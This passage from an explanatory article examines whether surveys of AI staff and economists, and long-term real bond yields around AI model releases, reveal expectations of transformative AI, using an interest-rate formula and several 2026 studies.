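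Both groups answered the same question, so differing definitions can't explain the gap between 91% and 39%. Anthropic's staff may know more, because they work with models before the public sees them. But people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to apply to AI companies, and employees who own shares gain if investors agree with them. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Selection may also have affected the economists' survey. It took about eight hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, or 3%, completed it. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' answers for experience and continent but couldn't adjust for respondents' interest in AI. The "slow" scenario was also quite ambitious, with AI handling half of all freelance software jobs that take a day, and respondents who expected less had no slower option.

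The forecasters also didn't gain or lose money based on their accuracy. Experts received $100 an hour and could win a prize for the best written explanation. Investors do lose money when they are wrong, so some economists have looked for AI forecasts in the bond market.

### What do interest rates show?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first proposed this test in an online essay, and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for later either. In both cases borrowers must offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. A standard formula for the first case is

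r = δ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption, δ is how strongly people prefer to consume now, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If δ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

Investors who thought explosive growth was merely possible would demand much less than 31%, because a bond's price reflects all the futures they consider possible. Suppose there is a probability p that a bond's payout will be almost worthless to its owner, who will be either dead or enormously rich. For a bond that pays out in T years, this raises the yearly yield by about

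−ln(1 − p) ÷ T.

| Chance of either extreme within 30 years | Addition to the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 5.4 points |

The test can therefore detect when investors are confident of a transformation, but if they saw only a 10% or 20% chance of one, the effect would be easy to miss among everything else that moves yields.

Long-term real rates were low when the essay appeared, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen a lot since. On 23 November 2026, inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.78% over ten years and 3.19% over thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). A ten-year auction that month produced the highest real yield since 2002. But the ten-year yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, and nothing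 like explosive growth followed.

The ten-year real yield has risen by about one percentage point in a year. If beliefs about these extremes caused the whole increase, the formula would imply that investors now see them as about 10 percentage points more likely within a decade. Other causes probably explain most of the increase. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, lists government deficits, expected rises in central bank rates, and borrowing by technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. AI companies are borrowing because they need money now, which could raise yields even if investors' beliefs about growth in 2040 had not changed.

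Analysts disagree about how much of the recent rise in long-term bond yields reflects expected growth. The bank ING attributes about a fifth of the rise to AI, and about 70% of that fifth, or about 14% of the rise, to the productivity and growth expected from AI, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. By the measure in Phillips (2026), *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, expectations of stronger growth from all causes were the main driver.

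It isn't certain that higher expected growth raises real interest rates. Chow and colleagues found that it does, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a much less clear relationship. The results may differ partly because earlier studies often used short-term rates, which depend more on central banks.

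If better AI makes investors expect explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should rise around major model releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 such releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that yields fell, which is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the test. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

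Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, reach a similar result for the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail without temporary shocks. Estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. They call the overall rise a puzzle.

Under the standard formula, the falls in yields would mean that each release made investors expect slightly slower consumption growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might shift wealth to rich households, which save more, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Either could lower yields even if investors expected faster growth.

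The economist Caleb Maresca has published models with opposite results for interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households save to own a larger share of the future AI workforce, and this competition pushes interest rates up before the AI arrives. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
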